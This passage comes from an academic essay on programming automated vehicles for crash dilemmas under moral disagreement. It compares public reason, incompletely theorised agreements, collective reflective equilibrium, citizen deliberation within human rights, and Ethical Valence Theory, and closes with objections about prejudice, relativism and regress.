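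A survey could separate the factors by varying whether the vehicle it describes has a good or average safety record, whether the company was honest or evasive after a crash, whether the vehicle was at fault, and whether the vehicle followed a rule that favoured passengers. If researchers assigned the 16 combinations at random, they could estimate how much each factor changed people's willingness to ride in the vehicle and, separately, their willingness to have it on their street. The second measure matters more for pedestrians and cyclists, who encounter the vehicle whether or not they book a ride.

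## Can a vehicle be acceptable when no moral theory is agreed to be correct?

An automated vehicle can be acceptable in the sense that people accept it, that its rules are legitimate, or that it acts rightly. Its rules are legitimate if whoever chose them had the right to impose them on people who disagree. It acts rightly if it does what its designers morally ought to have made it do. Acceptability, as opposed to acceptance, depends on legitimacy and right action.

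Popularity, legitimacy and moral correctness can each exist without the others. A company could use excellent safety figures to hide its vehicles' strong preference for passengers, and the vehicles would be popular without being legitimate. A parliament could debate openly, vote fairly and still adopt a rule that wrongs cyclists. An engineer working alone might happen to program the right rule but have no authority to impose it on a city.

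People can accept a vehicle whether or not any moral theory is correct, because acceptance is a fact about what people do and think. Legitimacy requires some moral premises, such as that people exposed to a risk deserve a say in it, but utilitarians and Kantians can both hold these. If there are moral truths, a vehicle's behaviour is right or wrong whether or not anybody agrees on the theory, but disagreement makes it harder to show which. This difficulty matters little when every serious theory implies the same action, as when a vehicle can brake for a child on an empty road, but it matters a great deal when the vehicle has to hit either the child or a wall.

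### Reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept

A driver who turns left across oncoming traffic takes a negligible risk. Himmelreich (2020) points out in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that a company deciding whether its whole fleet should make such turns faces a significant number of expected injuries. If one turn in ten million injured somebody, a fleet making 200 million turns a year would injure about 20 people. It seems fair to ask the company to justify its decision to the whole city, which nobody would ask of the driver.

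Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, take their standard for such a justification from Rawls's later political philosophy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules for automated vehicles affect basic rights, such as the rights to life, bodily integrity and freedom of movement.
2. A rule that affects basic rights is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen could accept the justification for it.
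3. Reasonable citizens of a free society hold incompatible religions, philosophies and worldviews, and will go on doing so.
4. The justification therefore cannot rest on any one of these. It has to start from moral commitments that reasonable citizens share.

Rawls called these shared commitments an overlapping consensus, because people reach them from different starting points. A utilitarian could support a political duty never to treat people as objects, believing that society is better off overall with this duty, even if breaking it would sometimes do more good. Public reason means arguing about basic political questions from such shared commitments.

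Shared commitments can still conflict. People may believe both that everyone has a right to mobility and that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. Brändle and Schmidt would collect all the relevant commitments, compare different ways of adjusting them, and adopt the system that is most plausible as a whole. In one of their examples, a vehicle moves away from a cyclist even though this raises the risk of hitting an object. One reason for this is that the cyclist would be hurt worse than the passenger, and another is that the passenger created the danger by travelling in a fast, heavy car. Citizens would have to balance both reasons against others, such as the need for efficient transport.

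Brändle and Schmidt intend this as a middle way between two earlier positions. In 2018, Himmelreich called the design of these vehicles primarily a political problem and not a moral one. Keeling objected that if a society chose an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. Brändle and Schmidt answer that political justification already starts from moral commitments, so nobody has to choose between the two.

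#### When people share too little

How much this method can settle depends on how much people agree on. If they agree on a lot, they may be able to justify precise rules, such as requiring a vehicle in a dilemma to keep its direction unless swerving would significantly reduce the risk to the worst-off party. For cases where people agree on little, Brändle and Schmidt suggest, as a stopgap, holding automated vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They find this unsatisfying because traffic law relies on abilities such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to code, and because software could follow better rules than a human can.

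The surveys suggest that most countries are somewhere in between, since people largely agree about ignoring gender and social status but disagree about age. Brändle and Schmidt also warn against treating a majority in the Moral Machine as a justification rather than as one input, because the standard is what all reasonable citizens could accept.

They think too little agreement might even justify a ban. If every vehicle followed utilitarian rules, a Kantian might feel unable to use one, and she could be shut out of the transport system as the technology spread. Her complaint is legitimate, but a ban also needs justification. If automated vehicles are much safer than human drivers, people put at risk by a ban could reasonably object to it, so every option imposes risks on some people who have not accepted them.

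#### Stability and self-government

One reason Brändle and Schmidt give for demanding shared justifications is stability. A bargain between drivers' and cyclists' associations lasts only until one side gains power, whereas people have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their sense of justice. Stable rules would also help engineers, who need years to develop a vehicle.

The other reason is political autonomy, which people have when they can see a law as one they would have made after thinking it through. Neufeld (2022) defends public reason on similar grounds and argues that citizens cannot share this autonomy under accounts of public justification that do without public reasons. Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, replies that in realistic circumstances the appeal to autonomy will often count against public reason. For example, if most people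 in a town would, on reflection, base traffic law on their religion, a requirement to leave religion out might not feel like self-government to them. Andersson thinks a revised idea of autonomy can avoid the problem, so his criticism weakens this defence more than public reason itself.

The test also depends on who counts as "reasonable." It has to exclude someone who wants vehicles to spare his own ethnic group, or no rule could pass. But if it excludes everyone who rejects the proposed rule, agreement is guaranteed and is no evidence that the rule is acceptable. A fair test has to fix who counts as reasonable before anyone knows which rule each person will support.

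### Agreeing on the rule without agreeing on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about theory can often agree on particular cases, and that courts and legislatures can rely on this. He called these incompletely theorised agreements. Rawls looked for shared principles, while Sunstein's agreements can be as modest as a minimum distance for passing cyclists. The law can set that distance without adopting a moral theory. A utilitarian supports it because it prevents injuries, and a Kantian because squeezing past treats the cyclist's safety as less important than the driver's time.

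UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, is an existing example of such a rule. According to Hölzer, it sets three conditions for swerving to avoid a crash. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the people in the vehicle and for other road users. It must not cause a collision with someone else in the vehicle's predicted path, and it must not force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. Engineers can test a vehicle against these conditions without deciding which moral theory is correct.

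Such agreements may not extend to new cases. Two people may agree on 20 traffic situations for different reasons, and those reasons may support opposite decisions in the 21st. A judge can wait until the 21st case arises, but software has to respond at once. Its designers must therefore extend the agreement in advance, which they cannot do without favouring one person's reasons over the other's.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a more systematic method. Policymakers first screen public preferences for bias and unreliable answers, then check how well the remaining preferences fit with several serious moral theories. They do not try to find out which theory is true. The more theories a widely held preference fits, the stronger its claim to shape policy. Applied to three of the Moral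 Machine's results, the method gives this picture:

| Feature | Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more | Equal chances, or no change of course |
| Gender | Save women | Ignore it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Age | Save the young | Favour the young | Probably favour the young if the age gap is large | Ignore it |

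Savulescu and colleagues reject gender as a basis for choosing whom to save, support saving more lives, and leave age for further deliberation. They acknowledge that Kantian ideas can be applied in other ways. Few people seem to think that everyone should get an equal chance of being saved regardless of how many people are in each group. In an earlier survey about intensive care, only 2 of 109 people said they would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five.

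When theories with different starting points agree, this is some evidence that their shared answer is right. But the result depends on which theories are included and whether two versions of one theory count separately. Savulescu and colleagues have no formula for cases where a popular preference fits some theories and conflicts with others. They conclude that a policy based on such a preference may be legitimate but has only a qualified moral justification.

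### Letting citizens decide, within human rights

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". According to Hölzer's review, they reason that moral theorising about traffic is supposed to guide action, so the people it guides must be able to understand and use it. They also hold that theory alone cannot settle the rules, because philosophers disagree, and that surveys cannot settle them either, because a majority can be wrong. They therefore want a broad public debate in which philosophers help by formulating principles, working out their implications and criticising them.

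They adopt the method of Savulescu and colleagues and add human rights as a tie-breaker. Age is their main example. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young, but most people in Bigman and Gray's second study chose equal treatment. Utilitarians would favour the young, but Kantians would not. Since this leaves the verdict unclear, they apply the human right to equality, and the vehicle ignores age.

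Hölzer supports the general approach but finds gaps in it. The book does not explain how much weight public opinion should have relative to theory. Human rights may also add little as a separate source, because a ban on age discrimination repeats what Kantian ethics already implies. And if three policies all respect human rights, the tie-breaker cannot be used to choose among them.

The review also questions one of the book's central statistics. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's research still wanted to save more lives when equality was an option, and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer reads the supplementary data for the second study as showing the reverse. That would be surprising if correct, because this was the only question in the first study on which equality was not the most common choice. A mislabelled row in the data could explain the discrepancy, but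 this should be checked. Other surveys also found a preference for saving more lives, so that finding does not depend on this statistic.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, adds a technical problem that voting cannot solve. Current vehicles cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount people. They also detect small children less reliably than they detect adults. Citizens could vote unanimously for equal protection and still get a vehicle that protects children less well. They would then have to decide how much of this unequal treatment to tolerate while the sensors improve, which none of the surveys about crashes covered.

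### Serving a community's own ends

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, want lawmakers to set moral theory aside altogether. Their argument depends on a distinction between two questions:

1. Someone thinking morally asks, "What shall I do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake?" Someone thinking politically asks, "What shall we do, given our ends and the means we have?"
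2. A lawmaker who regulates automated vehicles faces the political question.
3. A good answer to the political question is one that serves the community's ends.
4. The lawmaker therefore does not need to know which moral theory is correct.

People's moral views still matter to lawmakers, but as social facts. A rule that outrages most citizens will probably fail, and preserving people's moral convictions where possible is one of society's goals. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues add that discovering the true moral theory would not remove the political problem. Some experts would reject it and give the government conflicting advice, and ministers would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

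The approach can produce definite rules. A community that wants to save as many lives as possible might require vehicles to protect pedestrians in most circumstances, because pedestrians are more vulnerable. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say this rule does not favour one part of society over another, since anyone can walk one day and travel by car the next. They also oppose letting buyers choose the settings, and want all the automated vehicles in a territory to operate as a single fleet under the same rules.

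The claim that everyone takes both roles is only partly true. Some people almost never travel by car, and others rarely walk along a busy road. Their interests in the rule differ permanently, so someone has to decide whose ends count as the community's. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues treat finding and ranking these ends as mainly an empirical matter and leave it to others. But a survey finding that 70% of a town values short journeys above cyclists' safety would not establish that this is what "we" want. Brändle and Schmidt suspect that the approach cannot properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority, though they leave a full discussion for later.

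Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply to such doubts that politics has a built-in aim. Good argumentation succeeds in showing a claim to be correct, and good politics likewise succeeds in answering the "we" question well. This explains how a policy can be good as politics, but legitimacy also requires a reason why a cyclist who rejects the town's priorities should accept the policy, and their reply does not provide one.

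The four arguments therefore support different claims:

| Argument | People accept the vehicle | Its rules are legitimate | It acts rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reason | Likely to last once people accept the justification | Succeeds as far as shared commitments reach | Gives some support, since the rule fits many moral outlooks |
| Agreement on cases | Likely in the agreed cases | Helps, but someone still needs authority to decide new cases | Good evidence where serious theories agree |
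| Citizens decide, within human rights | Plausible but untested | Succeeds in outline, without a rule for balancing | Rules out some wrongs |
| The community's ends | Likely if most people hold those ends | Fails on its own | Does not try to show this |

### Is Ethical Valence Theory a neutral frame?

Evans and colleagues meant to leave the choice of moral theory open, but they described the 2020 version as "a pluralist form of act consequentialism" under contractualist constraints. The vehicle evaluates each action by its results and takes several kinds of moral consideration into account, but there are limits on which complaints may be combined. Each part of this description is a position that some moral theorists reject.

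They also gave common-sense morality a special status. They saw a strong reason to prefer theories that do not revise it, and a weaker reason to dismiss theories that fail to capture widely held attitudes. Many utilitarians think common sense is often mistaken and needs revising, so the framework starts with a presumption against their view.

A strict utilitarian would also have rejected the 2020 version because it did not add up the harm, and because it ranked groups by counting people without regard to how badly a crash would hurt each of them. She would also see no basic reason to favour passengers, though at most she might accept doing so as a way to get more people into safer cars. Evans and colleagues themselves said in 2023 that utilitarianism does not naturally accommodate this sort of partiality.

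The 2023 version suits her much better. If designers choose the rule that sums expected harm, count every person and give everyone a weight of 1, they have programmed something close to her theory. The sum still leaves out fear, delay and grief, but designers could add these.

A Kantian has a deeper difficulty, because the framework's main inputs are harms, probabilities and valences, none of which records how a harm comes about. She can remove the ranking of people by giving everyone the same valence, and she might accept a special duty to passengers if the company has promised to protect them. But for her, a vehicle that steers into a cyclist to slow itself down uses the cyclist as a means, while one that hits a cyclist who is in its only escape route may not. If the expected harms and valences are the same in both cases, any profile that uses only those numbers must treat the cases alike.

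No choice of weights can solve this, because the numbers lack the necessary information. Designers would have to add a filter that removes forbidden actions before the calculation starts. The Rawlsian rule in the 2023 chapter already uses such filters to keep the vehicle off the pavement, so the extension is possible. The Kantian would then accept the calculation only for choosing among the actions her filter allows, while the utilitarian would want the filter switched off.

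The framework is therefore useful as a common notation. Two people can write down their positions in it, run them on the same street and see exactly where the results differ. It cannot judge neutrally between them, and probably nothing could. According to a contribution to *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, there is no single right answer about which value to put first, yet developers have to choose, and the technology reflects their choice. A framework can be legitimate without being neutral, but the people who live with it need reasons to accept it that do not depend on first accepting someone else's theory.

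### Objections

#### Popular prejudice

Vehicle rules based on public opinion may reflect prejudice. Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler raise this concern about the Moral Machine on human rights grounds. The Moral Machine did not test whether people would rather save members of their own ethnic group. Savulescu and colleagues think many people would, since smaller studies have found that people put compatriots before foreigners and sometimes discriminate by race, class or disability.

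Leaving the public out would not remove bias, because moral theories also depend on intuitions, and philosophers' intuitions can change with the order they read cases in. Savulescu and colleagues warn that excluding ordinary people's views could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

A better approach is to guarantee a minimum set of rights, whatever surveys show people prefer. This does not require agreement on which moral theory is correct, because utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers can support the same rights for different reasons. These rights would prohibit a rule based on ethnicity, however many people wanted it.

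Screening out prejudiced preferences is harder when people disagree about what counts as prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues say that screening can rely on moral claims nobody seriously disputes, so it need not assume any one moral theory. This works for skin colour but less well for disability, because some people think a preference for saving non-disabled people reflects a real difference in well-being, while others think it reflects ignorance about disabled people's lives. Either keeping or excluding that preference takes a side. When programming a vehicle, excluding it is safer, because a person wrongly ranked lower could die.

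#### A machine that reasons better than its public

Common opinion has often been wrong. Savulescu and colleagues mention an argument that moral progress, such as the abolition of the slave trade and the emancipation of women, came from reasoning that challenged popular views. If careful moral reasoning could produce a better rule than the public would choose, perhaps a vehicle should follow that rule even if this makes it unpopular, and so one of what Leben calls "morally superior robot villains".

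A vehicle's unpopularity matters morally because a vehicle that fewer people use can save fewer lives. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year in a city. A strictly impartial vehicle prevents 90% of the deaths in the traffic it replaces, but it replaces only 30% of the city's traffic, so 73 people still die. A vehicle that slightly favours its passengers prevents 88% but replaces 60% of the traffic, so about 47 people die. Someone who cares only about saving lives should prefer the second vehicle.

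This reply depends on people being free to refuse. If the city banned human driving, the impartial vehicle would leave 10 deaths and the other vehicle 12. The remaining objection to the impartial vehicle would be that the city had imposed a contested moral view on people who never agreed to it. A critic could answer that two lives matter more than the procedure. A defender of the procedure could reply that nobody has shown the public how to tell superior moral reasoning from a company's certainty about its own theory. The defender has the better case on legitimacy, but the critic may still be right that the impartial vehicle acts better, and arguments about uptake or procedure cannot refute that.

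#### Relativism

A framework designed for moral disagreement need not treat every moral view as equally good. People can design a fair procedure for living with disagreement while believing that some of the parties are mistaken. Nor does disagreement show that there is no right answer. Doctors once disagreed about what causes stomach ulcers, but that did not mean ulcers had no cause. Savulescu and colleagues leave open whether their method leads to moral truth, which is different from denying that there is any.

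Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say they are not moral relativists. They distinguish between harmful relativism, the view that there are no objective standards for telling good politics from bad, and harmless relativism, the view only that a decision can be good in one place and bad in another. For example, leaving a wider gap beside cyclists might suit a city with empty streets but cause dangerous congestion in a crowded one.

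Their own approach is more exposed to the charge than public reason is. If a community ranked the lives of old people lower, a law that served this priority would count as good politics there. They can fairly reply that people could still criticize the law morally, because their approach allows people to judge any political decision that way. But this means that their political standard cannot be the only test of whether a vehicle is acceptable.

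#### Choosing the rule for choosing

Designers who want to avoid choosing a single moral theory may combine several or hold a vote. But the rule for combining theories or counting votes is itself a moral choice, as the dispute over counting cars or people shows. If they vote on that rule, they need another rule for that vote, and so on. Evans and colleagues concede in the 2023 chapter that programming a moral approach is less of a problem than selecting it and justifying it to society.

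Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues describe the general form of this problem, Agrippa's trilemma: an attempt to justify a standard seems to end in a circle, go on forever or stop at an arbitrary point. They respond by appealing to the built-in aim of politics. Brändle and Schmidt instead start from commitments people already share and allow later reflection to revise any of them. This starting point does not have to be certain, and it is not arbitrary because people have reasons for these commitments.

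The regress is a problem for frameworks based on a single moral theory as well as for those that combine moral positions. A manufacturer that programs pure utilitarianism still has to justify choosing it, and will face the same trilemma. The regress also refutes any claim that using a voting rule or a formula frees people from making the moral choice.

The choice of how to count votes often makes no practical difference. If every plausible method favours giving cyclists the wider gap, a city can adopt that gap without deciding which method is best. Where the methods give different results, someone with recognised authority has to make a provisional decision. A parliament could adopt one rule for five years, require companies to publish the harm to each group of road users, and then vote again. Adopting the rule would not prove it right, but cyclists who lost the first vote could use the published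 data as evidence in the second.
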